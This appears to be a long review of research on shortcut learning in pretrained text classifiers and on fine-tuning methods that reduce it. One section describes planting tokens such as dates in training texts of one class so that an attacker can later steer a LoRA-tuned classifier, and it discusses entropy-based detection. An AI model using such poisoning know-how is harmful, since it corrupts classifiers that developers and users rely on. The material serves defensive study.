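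The developer of a text classifier could try the same with small sets of edited sentences, such as reviews in which only the opinion changes. The number of examples needed would probably depend on the shortcut, since models learned HANS's templates almost immediately but still made errors on PAWS after training on nearly 12,000 pairs.

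## Which features pretrained models prefer when the labels do not decide

When Tu and colleagues deleted counterexamples, they also made the shortcut a better predictor of the remaining labels. A cleaner test uses training data in which two features both match the label in every example, so a rule based on either feature fits the data perfectly. If the classifier tends to follow one rule rather than the other on new text, that tendency must come from the model and the training method. Machine-learning researchers call it an inductive bias.

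Suppose a developer wants to separate code from prose, but all the code in the training data contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test only |
| English | Test only | Training, label Y |

The rules "code is X" and "Spanish is X" both label every training passage correctly. An in-distribution test cannot separate them because, like the training set, it contains only Spanish code and English prose. The rules give different labels to Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that labels Spanish prose X and English code Y has learned to detect the language, and one that does the opposite has learned to detect code.

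General theory suggests that networks favour features that are easy to read from their input. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work on images in which networks usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode before training. A pretrained model starts fine-tuning with the representation it learned in pretraining, so pretraining could change which feature is easier to decode at that point.

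### How much text RoBERTa needed

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The surface features were whether a sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is in title case. The linguistic features require some knowledge of grammar:

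- whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept";
- whether it has an adjective;
- whether its main verb ends in "-ing";
- whether it has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" (where Sue is the one who is eager) or of "Sue is likely to sleep" (where "likely" does not describe Sue).

In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb in "-ing" and contained "the", as in "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". The negative sentences had neither feature, but had an "-ing" verb in a subordinate clause, so a classifier could not detect the linguistic feature just by looking for the ending. The test sentences came from different templates, and each had exactly one of the two features.

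The researchers scored each classifier by the Matthews correlation between its predictions and the linguistic labels. If the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and a classifier follows the linguistic feature in the same share *a* of each, its score is 2*a* − 1. The score is therefore 1 for a classifier that always follows the linguistic feature and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

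Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa Base, whose pretraining data they estimated at 30 billion words. They first checked that each model could learn each feature when the labels were unambiguous. Nearly all could, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager" construction. They excluded runs that failed this check from the main comparison.

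The models therefore had access to both features, but those with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface one. Only RoBERTa Base consistently preferred linguistic features, though it still often chose the surface feature. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule and recorded the proportion at which the models began to favor the linguistic rule.

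| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa Base) | Already partly there with none |

The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favored title case. When the competing cue was the presence of "the", RoBERTa Base was the only model that usually preferred the linguistic feature without counterexamples.

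The amount of text may not explain all of this difference. RoBERTa Base also learned from news and web pages, which the smaller collections lacked, and the researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller collections. They tested no models pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so where the preference changes is very uncertain. But among the models they pretrained themselves on the same kinds of text, the number of counterexamples needed also fell as the amount of text increased, which supports their claim that more pretraining strengthens the preference.

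RoBERTa made errors on HANS despite its preference for grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that entailment depends on a combination of grammar, word meaning and world knowledge, and that a model may need much more data to prefer such a combination than to prefer a single grammatical feature.

### Extractability and the need for counterexamples

BERT's failures on HANS are puzzling because its representations already contain much of the relevant information. Other researchers had used those representations to identify who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that a classifier's use of a core feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with the spurious one, and on how many training examples contradict the spurious one.

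They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the texts and the pretrained model. The sender divides the labels into blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so

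MDL = Σₖ Σᵢ −log₂ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where i runs over the examples in block k, and pₖ comes from the classifier trained on the earlier blocks. The first block has no classifier, so each of its labels costs 1 bit when there are two possible values.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the first block has 10, which take 10 bits to encode. If the classifier then gives every correct label a probability of 0.999, the other 990 add only 1.4 bits, so the MDL is about 11 bits. If it gives them only 0.9, they add 150 bits and the MDL is about 160. A low MDL means that the classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately. Lovering and colleagues defined the relative extractability of the core feature as the spurious feature's MDL divided by the core feature's. If the spurious feature's MDL is 11 bits and the core feature's is 160, the ratio is about 0.07.

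The first test of the idea used a small network without pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which was just as easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the spurious feature. In another case, the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched. This was harder to extract, with an MDL about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

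For pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues used 20 pairs of features in the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because a negation inside the relative clause does not permit "ever" outside it. The core feature is the position of the negation, and the spurious one is its mere presence. They started with 2,000 training examples in which the two features always agreed, then added counterexamples at rates from 0.1% to 50%. For each pair, they found the lowest rate at which the classifier's F-score exceeded 0.99.

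The models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models followed it without any counterexamples.

This qualifies Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models need counterexamples. A model may need none if it extracts the shortcut less easily than the core feature, and a great many if it extracts the shortcut much more easily. Lovering and colleagues' models could learn either feature on its own, so they failed because the features competed, not because the models couldn't represent the core one.

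The researchers did not freeze the model when they measured MDL, so they were using how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature alone to predict which one it learns when both are present. This makes the prediction less surprising than it may sound. They also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. A researcher could test this by making a feature easier to extract through intermediate training and then checking whether the classifier uses it more.

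Extractability measured after fine-tuning is also a poor guide to reliance. Mendelson and Belinkov found that spurious features were easier to extract from models trained on balanced data, although balancing should reduce reliance on them. Joshi and colleagues explain that a feature such as "not" remains necessary for the task. The classifier learns to combine it with other words, and a probe can recover it from the combinations.

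*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that models trained on a reward, like those trained on labels, tend to use features that are easier to extract. Researchers have also applied the ambiguous design to examples in a prompt, though *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extractability is hard to define in that setting.

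### Feature strength

An experiment from August 2026 tested whether a single number per feature could predict which of two features a classifier would follow. It covered 37 features with two values each, including the language of a passage, capital letters, emotional tone, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim instead of correcting it). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could supply examples of all four combinations of the two features' values. Each of these pairs provides two ambiguous training sets, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests.

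Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Both classes covered the same topics, so topic could not reveal the label. The experimenter trained two main kinds of classifier from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Full fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights to train it to answer "X" or "Y" after a passage. A linear probe left the model unchanged and learned only a weighted sum of its activations, the numbers it computes from the text, averaged over the passage. After fine-tuning on Spanish code and English prose, the model sorted new passages by language.

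To measure the result of a contest between features A and B, the experimenter averaged the log-odds with which the classifier favoured A over B in the two held-out cells. Each feature then received a strength s, chosen so that

average log-odds for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

The strengths work like chess ratings. If two features have strengths of 6 and 2, the difference of 4 corresponds to predicted odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of following the stronger one. Strengths fitted without a given pair predicted the correct winner for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The preferences were also nearly always consistent. When A beat B and B beat C, A beat C in 98.4% of cases under fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

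These predictions cover new pairings of features that had already been tested against others. A developer with an entirely new feature would first have to test it against some others, whereas Lovering and colleagues' measure requires only training on each feature alone.

Features that alter the whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits ("l3tt3rs"), were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data contained emotional passages that were false and unemotional passages that were true. The classifier learned the tone and confidently put an unemotional passage full of falsehoods in the same class as the true ones. A developer who trains a lie detector on lies that differ in style from the truthful examples could get a style detector without noticing. In a larger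 model, Qwen3.6-27B, all four of the weak features named above became stronger under fine-tuning, harmful advice most of all.

For probes, a simple calculation explains why one number per feature works so well. Suppose that each feature shifts the model's average activations by a fixed vector, a for the first feature and b for the second, and that the direction of the shift depends on the feature's value. The two training classes then have their centres at m + a + b and m − a − b, where m is the overall average. A simple probe measures how far a new passage lies from m in the direction a + b. For a passage that has the first feature but not the second, this gives

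(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. With lengths of 3 and 2, the score is 5 in favour of the first feature. Training on the opposite diagonal gives the same result, so it should not matter which values of the two features occur together.

In fine-tuning, how the features were paired sometimes affected which one the model learned. It learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones were sad, but confidence when the pairing was reversed. Assigning each feature a single strength cannot explain such reversals, and the experimenter found no reliable way to predict them. The two methods' rankings of the features had a rank correlation of only 0.63. When two features were about equally strong, the model learned neither in roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every passage the same label.

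When the prompt named the intended feature, for example by asking the model to sort passages by how many exact figures they contain, the fine-tuned classifier usually relied more on that feature. The instruction had little effect on the probes, because these probes use only the model's internal representation of the passage, which hardly changed.

Counterexamples helped with both methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. In another test, the experimenter trained on three of the four cells, for instance by adding English code labelled as code. The classifier got the remaining cell right in 69% of pairs. It failed consistently when the strength gap exceeded about 12.7 (odds of more than 300,000 to 1), and most of these failures involved behaviours such as lying. This agrees with Lovering and colleagues' finding that a harder core feature requires more evidence against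 the shortcut.

All these results come from passages written to display particular features, which may be more or less obvious there than in ordinary text. A person designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story was right.

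The rankings seem similar across models. Feature strengths measured with probes had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from four other models, and strengths measured by fine-tuning had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. But all these models were pretrained, so their agreement does not show that pretraining produced the ranking. For example, a network with random starting weights would probably also detect the replacement of letters with digits easily, because it changes almost every word.

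### Social biases from pretraining

Pretraining may also give a model associations that developers do not want, such as between an occupation and a gender. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether these associations carry over to a fine-tuned classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, with pronouns such as "she" removed, and to detect toxicity in about 130,000 comments by Wikipedia editors.

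In the biographies, the pretrained model's gender associations had little effect on the classifier's gender gaps. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the original biography used "he" rather than "she". This ratio hardly changed when the researchers applied a method for reducing the model's gender associations before fine-tuning. A network with random starting weights and no pretraining showed nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

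The labelled data explained much more. After adjusting for differences between models, Steed and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy. In toxicity classification, a 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning an identity word went with a 6.3% increase in false alarms, compared with 3.7% for a one-standard-deviation increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with the word.

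Pretraining mattered more when Steed and colleagues removed from the training data every comment that mentioned an identity word. The pretrained classifier then raised false alarms less often, but their pattern across identity words barely changed (the correlation with the original pattern was 0.93). The classifier still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Without pretraining, the pattern disappeared, with a correlation of 0.09.

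Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem may explain this. Like the emojis in the earlier example, the word "gay" no longer appears in the training data, so the data cannot correct what the model learned about it from the web. Adding harmless comments that contain the word might work better. Changing proportions alone may not be enough, however, since balancing the pronouns within each occupation barely affected the gaps in the biography task.

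Classifiers can also inherit the effects of earlier fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a model with a bias-reduction method, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another task without that method. According to Steed and colleagues, the first stage can reduce bias in the later task. When developers adapt a model only through its prompt, no new training overwrites its associations. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports a strong correlation between gender bias before and after prompting when models work out whom a pronoun refers to.

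### What a better inductive bias can mean

The claim that pretraining gives a model a better inductive bias could mean that the model prefers the core feature even when the labels fit a shortcut equally well. RoBERTa Base does so for some grammatical features when the shortcut is sentence length or the presence of "the", but much less so when it is title case. Lovering and colleagues' models also preferred the core feature in the pairs where it was easier to extract. In most of the tests of Qwen3-1.7B where the core feature was lying or sycophancy, the model did not prefer it.

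There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples a model needs before it follows the core feature. Warstadt and colleagues compared models with different amounts of pretraining and found that those with more needed fewer counterexamples. But their evidence covers only four grammatical features in artificial sentences. Neither they nor Lovering and colleagues tested whether pretraining has the same effect on features such as a reviewer's opinion or the intention to insult.

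Whether a preference is "better" also depends on the task. An ambiguous dataset does not determine whether the main verb or title case is the right feature to use. RoBERTa's preference for grammar would help a developer classifying sentences by their structure, but could hinder one looking for headlines by their capital letters. Similarly, a negative association with "gay" may help a model predict the next word in hostile web text, but it causes false alarms when the same model screens comments.

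## How the method of fine-tuning changes robustness

A developer fine-tuning a pretrained model on a labelled dataset chooses which weights to train, on which examples and with what loss. These choices can change how much the classifier relies on a shortcut. Sometimes the network already represents the core feature but the final layer gives it too little weight, so retraining that layer may be enough. Other methods change the training examples or the loss, and most require information that ordinary fine-tuning does not, such as which examples contain the shortcut.

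### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Full fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained network and the new final layer at the same time. The final layer starts with arbitrary weights, so early updates change the pretrained network to suit those weights. Kumar and colleagues named this problem feature distortion in 2022. They found that, compared with training only the final layer, full fine-tuning can perform better on in-distribution data but worse on out-of-distribution data, though their evidence came mostly from images.

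A tiny network is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that pretraining has produced a network that measures a reviewer's opinion as

h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where x₁ is the opinion expressed in ordinary words, x₂ is the opinion expressed in slang, and b₁ and b₂ are both 1. The final layer multiplies h by a weight v, which starts at 0, and the correct score is x₁ + x₂. None of the training reviews contains slang.

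If the developer trains only the final layer, v rises to 1, and the classifier scores slang correctly without having seen any. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With squared error and very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. Both methods fit the training reviews perfectly, but b₂ stays at 1 in full fine-tuning because slang never occurred in training, so the classifier gives an opinion in slang only 79% of the correct score.

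Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error to correct and b₁ does not move. In a real network some error remains, but the early updates are smaller and less arbitrary.

Freezing the pretrained network protects its handling of unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't remove a shortcut that fits the training labels. Grunenwald and colleagues kept their pretrained network frozen, yet their ERM classifier still failed when the token planted in book reviews indicated the wrong label. The network represented the token as well as the review, and the final layer could lower its loss by using both.

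Fine-tuning can also change which words a network represents as similar. If a director's name and the word "brilliant" both occur mainly in positive reviews, training may move their vectors closer together, and later layers may then process the name as if it expressed an opinion. A developer can check for this by listing each word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. Penalising large changes to the network's weights or outputs should limit the effect.

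In 2021, Utama and colleagues found evidence in text that fine-tuning can remove robustness a model already has. They presented NLI as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, so that the model could answer with a word such as "yes" or "no" and did not need a new final layer. Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples raised accuracy on ordinary tests, but it also made the model more likely to infer entailment from word overlap than it was with the same prompt before fine-tuning. A simple explanation is that overlap predicted the labels in those examples. An arbitrary new layer cannot explain the loss, because none was added. The result agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' finding that some GPT models lost effective robustness as the number of fine-tuning examples grew.

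### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, a way to repair classifiers that already rely on a shortcut. The developer fine-tunes a model as usual, then discards its last layer and keeps the rest fixed. The remaining network converts each text in a separate, balanced dataset into a list of numbers, and the developer fits a logistic regression to these numbers. The developer repeats the fit on ten different balanced samples and averages the weights to make the result more stable.

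A balanced dataset has the same number of examples in every group. MultiNLI's smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 613 examples in the usual validation data, so a balanced set covering all six groups can have at most 3,678. Building even this small dataset requires knowing that negation is the problem.

Having improved BERT's worst-group accuracy in this way, Izmailov and colleagues asked whether more elaborate training would have produced a better network underneath. They compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

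f_DRO = arg min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

Here R_g is the average loss in group g. In the invented film reviews, the 50 counterexamples make up 5% of the ERM average, so a classifier can get all of them wrong and still have a low average loss. Under group DRO, each group of 25 counterexamples counts as much as each group of 475 ordinary reviews. If a classifier can read opinions with 90% accuracy, using the opinion alone gives 90% accuracy in every group, while following the name gives 0% in two of them. Using the opinion therefore gives a lower group DRO loss, although overall accuracy on ID data is 90%, compared with 95% for following the name.

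| Training method | MultiNLI, as trained | MultiNLI, last layer retrained | CivilComments, as trained | CivilComments, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67% | 73% | 61% | 79% |
| Group DRO | 74% | 73% | 80% | 77% |

These are approximate worst-group accuracies. Group DRO was much better than ERM before retraining, but the difference almost disappeared afterward. Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern on their image datasets and concluded that group DRO mainly improves the last layer, not the features. Developers may therefore want to try repairing an ordinary fine-tuned classifier before paying for group labels on the full training set.

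The comparison slightly favours retraining, since it fits the last layer to group-labelled validation data, while group DRO uses that data only to choose settings and when to stop training. But group DRO also uses group labels for the whole training set, which retraining does not need.

Group DRO worked much better when training was stopped early. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy fell from about 80% at the best point in training to about 71% at the end. A large network can eventually fit nearly every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so giving the worst group more weight has little effect. The damage was again mostly in the last layer. When Izmailov and colleagues retrained that layer in the overtrained classifier, worst-group accuracy returned to about 80%.

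The choice of pretrained model affected the features more than the choice between ERM and group DRO. On MultiNLI, pretraining BERT was crucial, but the choice of pretraining text mattered less. The more detailed comparisons used images. Across 78 classifiers of birds against misleading backgrounds, those with higher ID accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the relation was nearly linear. One type of network reached 56% without pretraining and 94% after supervised pretraining on ImageNet.

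These bird photographs are also an extreme case in which pretraining had already taught the model most of the task. Izmailov and colleagues took a larger network, pretrained on a collection that includes many of the same bird species, and trained only a last layer on the balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 94.0%, and fine-tuning the whole network beforehand raised it only to 94.3%. They therefore warn against using this dataset to measure what fine-tuning teaches a model. On their other image datasets, fine-tuning improved the features more clearly.

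### Adapters and planted tokens

Developers often fine-tune large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If W is a matrix of weights with 768 rows and 768 columns, LoRA uses

W + BA

where B has 768 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 768 columns. The number r is the rank. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 589,824 weights in W, while LoRA adjusts 1,536 numbers at rank 1 and 98,304 at rank 64.

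LoRA makes only a small correction to the model, so it might preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how easily models fine-tuned with LoRA pick up a shortcut. They inserted tokens such as dates, country names and web-page tags only into training texts with one of the labels. They used five models, with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and four datasets, including film reviews and biographies.

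In one test, they put a single date into every training text of one class and trained with rank 64. They then inserted a date into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

| Training data | Test texts labelled class 0 | Test texts labelled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every class 0 text | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every class 1 text | 512 | 24,488 |

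The date almost completely determined the prediction. If the test texts were split evenly between the two classes, the classifier in the middle row could have labeled at most 51.3% of them correctly.

This shows that anyone who can plant a token in the training data may later be able to control the classifier, but not that LoRA is more vulnerable than full fine-tuning. The date appeared in every training example with one label and in none with the other, so following it was the best strategy on that data. Tu and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models also followed a shortcut once the exceptions were removed.

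The effect of rank depended on how many tokens the researchers planted. In the lighter condition, half of the affected training texts contained one token each. As the rank increased, accuracy on unmodified film reviews stayed about the same, but accuracy on reviews with a helpful token rose sharply, so the larger adapters had learned to use the token. This detailed comparison used the smallest of the five models.

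In the heavier condition, where the planted tokens made up 10% of the length of each affected text, the gap between modified and unmodified reviews generally shrank as the rank rose. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that an adapter with more capacity can also learn from the rest of the text, whereas a very small one concentrates on the planted tokens. That would explain the result in the heavier condition, but not why extra capacity increased reliance on a single token in the lighter one. A developer therefore can't choose a safe rank without knowing how prominent the shortcut is.

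Neither larger models nor longer training removed the problem, and the position of the planted token made little difference. Cleaning the data did not reliably help either. Grammar checkers and paraphrasing language models sometimes kept the planted names and numbers because these looked like real content.

Mateos Salles and colleagues propose looking for words that leave unusually little uncertainty about the label. For a word t, this uncertainty is the conditional entropy

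H(y | t) = −Σ p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t)

A word that occurs equally often with two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a word that occurs with only one has an entropy of 0. "Adams", which occurs in positive reviews 95% of the time, has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. Measuring entropy would easily expose one repeated token. But if an attacker planted a different date in each text, no single date might occur often enough to stand out, and the developer would have to think of counting dates as a category.

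They also suggest checking the classifier's attention, which determines how much each word's representation draws on the others. When a classifier concentrates on a few planted tokens, its attention is less evenly spread, which lowers the attention's entropy. They treat entropy consistently below 95% of its usual level as a warning sign, though finding the usual level requires a clean classifier.

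### Editing the training examples

Counterfactual augmentation removes a shortcut by adding edited copies of the training examples. An editor changes just enough of each text to reverse its correct label. For example, "Adams's new film is brilliant" might become "Adams's new film is dreadful". If an editor did this for all 1,000 invented reviews, Adams would appear in 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, as would Brown. The names would still be in the reviews but would no longer predict the label.

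In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues made datasets of edited examples for sentiment classification and NLI. According to Izmailov and colleagues, Kaushik's team showed that adding the edited examples to the original ones reduced classifiers' reliance on spurious correlations in these datasets.

An editor must understand the task but does not need to know the shortcut. Even if nobody has noticed that Adams appears mostly in positive reviews, the edited copies will contain his name and break its link to positive reviews. This is an important advantage over a method that begins by sorting reviews by director. However, editing is expensive, and editors who habitually insert "not" may create a new cue like those in SNLI.

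The method is also less suitable for the features that Joshi and colleagues call necessary. An editor can change the opinion in a film review and keep the director's name, but often can't turn an entailment into a non-entailment without changing how many words the two sentences share. The classifier may then learn to handle only a few constructions from the edited pairs.

In a 2021 follow-up study, Kaushik and colleagues added noise to different parts of the text. Izmailov and colleagues report that noise in causal features lowered accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, while noise in non-causal features improved robustness. A developer who knows which words express an opinion might therefore get some of the benefit with less work by corrupting the other words. But people must mark the relevant words, and they may disagree about which ones matter.

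### Product of experts

Some methods deliberately train a second classifier to use the shortcut. In NLI, this biased classifier might receive only the hypothesis. Training then multiplies its probabilities by those of the main classifier, which sees both sentences:

p(y | premise, hypothesis) ∝ p_biased(y | hypothesis) · p_main(y | premise, hypothesis)

The developer keeps the biased classifier fixed and trains the main one so that the product of their predicted probabilities is accurate. The developer then discards the biased classifier and uses the main one alone. In 2019, Clark and colleagues used such ensembles to train classifiers to rely less on known dataset biases.

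Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding log-odds. In the invented film reviews, a name-only classifier contributes 2.94 to the log-odds of the label associated with the name. If opinions can be read with 90% accuracy, independently of the name, the main classifier only has to supply the remaining 2.20 from the opinion. It gains nothing by also using the name, because that would count the same evidence twice. When the main classifier is used alone, it is right on 90% of the counterexamples instead of none.

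The product also changes how much each review influences training. At the start, when the main classifier gives both labels a probability of one half, the product gives the correct label a probability of 95% on ordinary reviews and 5% on counterexamples. A review's influence is proportional to the probability the product gives the wrong label, so each counterexample has 19 times as much influence as an ordinary review, and the 50 counterexamples together have as much influence as the other 950 reviews.

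*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) tests this method on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters. Accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 test examples with both negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples that could easily be due to chance.

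Despite the paper's title, its method does not multiply any probabilities. It gives each training example the weight

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only classifier gives to any label, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An example receives less weight when that classifier is confident, whether it is right or wrong. This is a serious weakness. If the hypothesis is "Nobody is reading" and the correct label is entailment, a biased classifier that confidently predicts contradiction causes training to neglect one of the examples that would correct the shortcut. In the invented film reviews, the name-only classifier is 95% confident about every review, so all the weights are equal and the method is identical to ordinary ERM.

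The reported figures are also inconsistent. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.80% in another. The lower figure must be the relevant one, because a classifier that is right 57.7% of the time would have to agree with one that is right 89.10% of the time on at least 46.8% of the same test examples, and the agreement was 45.00%. Gururangan and colleagues' much simpler program reached 67.0% on SNLI from hypotheses alone, which suggests that Mathew's hypothesis-only classifier missed most of the cues it was supposed to identify.

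The fall in agreement may still be real. A perfect classifier would agree with a hypothesis-only classifier only when the latter is right, which is 45.80% of the time. The classifier with ordinary training agreed with it about four points more often than that, and the reweighted one slightly less often. But this is weak evidence for the method, particularly because the study of different weighting strengths was only a simulation.

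### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM looks for a classifier that works equally well, without adjustment, in several parts of the training data. Researchers call these parts environments. The usual version minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w multiplies the classifier's log-odds. If increasing or reducing the classifier's confidence would lower the loss in one environment, the derivative is not zero and the classifier incurs a penalty. The number λ determines how much the penalty counts.

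Suppose that a planted token agrees with the label in 70% of reviews in one environment and 90% in another, while the opinion agrees with it in 80% of reviews in both. A classifier that uses only the token, and assigns 80% probability to the label it indicates, has an average loss of 0.50. A classifier that uses only the opinion has the same average loss, so ERM alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

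But the token classifier is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so its derivatives are about 0.14 and −0.14. With λ at 100, its penalty is about 3.8, compared with a total loss of 1.0 over the two environments. The opinion classifier has no penalty, so IRM selects it.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three datasets, with three ways of producing a spurious correlation. In all nine combinations, IRM outperformed ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed, but its in-distribution accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. A small difference in the shortcut's reliability between the two environments was often enough for IRM to begin reducing reliance on it, and a larger difference generally helped more. When the shortcut was equally reliable in both, IRM behaved like ERM.

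They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession. Using a collection of biographies, they paired professions that are mostly male in the data with professions that are mostly female. Gender matched the usual pattern in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test. Averaged over ten pairs, ERM classified 43.35% of test biographies correctly and IRM 78.78%.

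Invariant risk minimization (IRM) helped more when the professions were similar. For the five closest pairs, such as physicians and nurses, accuracy rose from 28.3% with empirical risk minimization (ERM) to 72.3% with IRM. For the five most distant pairs, such as rappers and nurses, it rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. Descriptions of rapping and nursing have little in common, so even an ERM classifier can often tell them apart without relying on gender. For DJs and paralegals, ERM already scored 74.9%. IRM averaged 81.5%, but its scores varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain.

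This test was still favourable to IRM. The correlation came from real biographies, but the researchers chose examples to make its strength differ between environments. They also added noise to a quarter of the labels, which makes the text about a person's work less predictive of the label. Freezing the pretrained network may have helped IRM too, since a fully fine-tuned network could memorise the training labels and bring the loss and the penalty close to zero in every environment while still relying on the shortcut.

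Naturally occurring environments have been less useful. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that Dranker and colleagues used MultiNLI's genres as environments in 2021 and found little benefit. IRM did better when the researchers deliberately made a known bias more common in one environment than another. The genres may have helped little because the crowdworkers' habits were much the same in all of them, as Gururangan and colleagues' results indicate. IRM does not discourage a model from using a shortcut that is equally reliable throughout the training data.

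Setting λ also involves a trade-off. In the earlier results for actors' names in film reviews, λ was 100, and IRM relied less on the names than ERM did but was less accurate on the pooled OOD test. With a λ of 10, IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM on that test (74.5% to 73.9%) but kept most of ERM's sensitivity to the names. A developer who doesn't know how much the names will matter in use has no clear way to choose between the two values.

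### When nobody knows the shortcut

Most of the large improvements come from experiments in which the researchers already knew the shortcut and tested for it. These experiments provide little evidence about shortcuts that nobody has identified.

Removing one shortcut can make another more important. Suppose that long film reviews are positive 80% of the time, and that a classifier can read the opinion correctly in only 70% of mildly worded reviews. In these mild reviews, the director's name contributes 2.94 to the log-odds, the length 1.39 and the opinion 0.85. The name determines the label, even if the length and opinion both favor the other one. After a developer balances the names, the length outweighs the opinion and determines the label. The classifier would now pass any test that swapped directors' names, but would still misclassify many short, mildly positive reviews.

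Serrano and colleagues observed something similar when reweighting individual words strengthened the links between two-word sequences and labels. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for negation could have the same weakness, because the balanced examples may still contain other cues such as word overlap.

Some methods try to find the difficult examples without using information about what makes them difficult. Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, on the assumption that these are often counterexamples. In the invented film reviews, this works well if the first classifier follows the name whenever it conflicts with the opinion, since its errors are then exactly the 50 counterexamples. In real data, the errors also include mislabeled and ambiguous texts, which get extra weight too.

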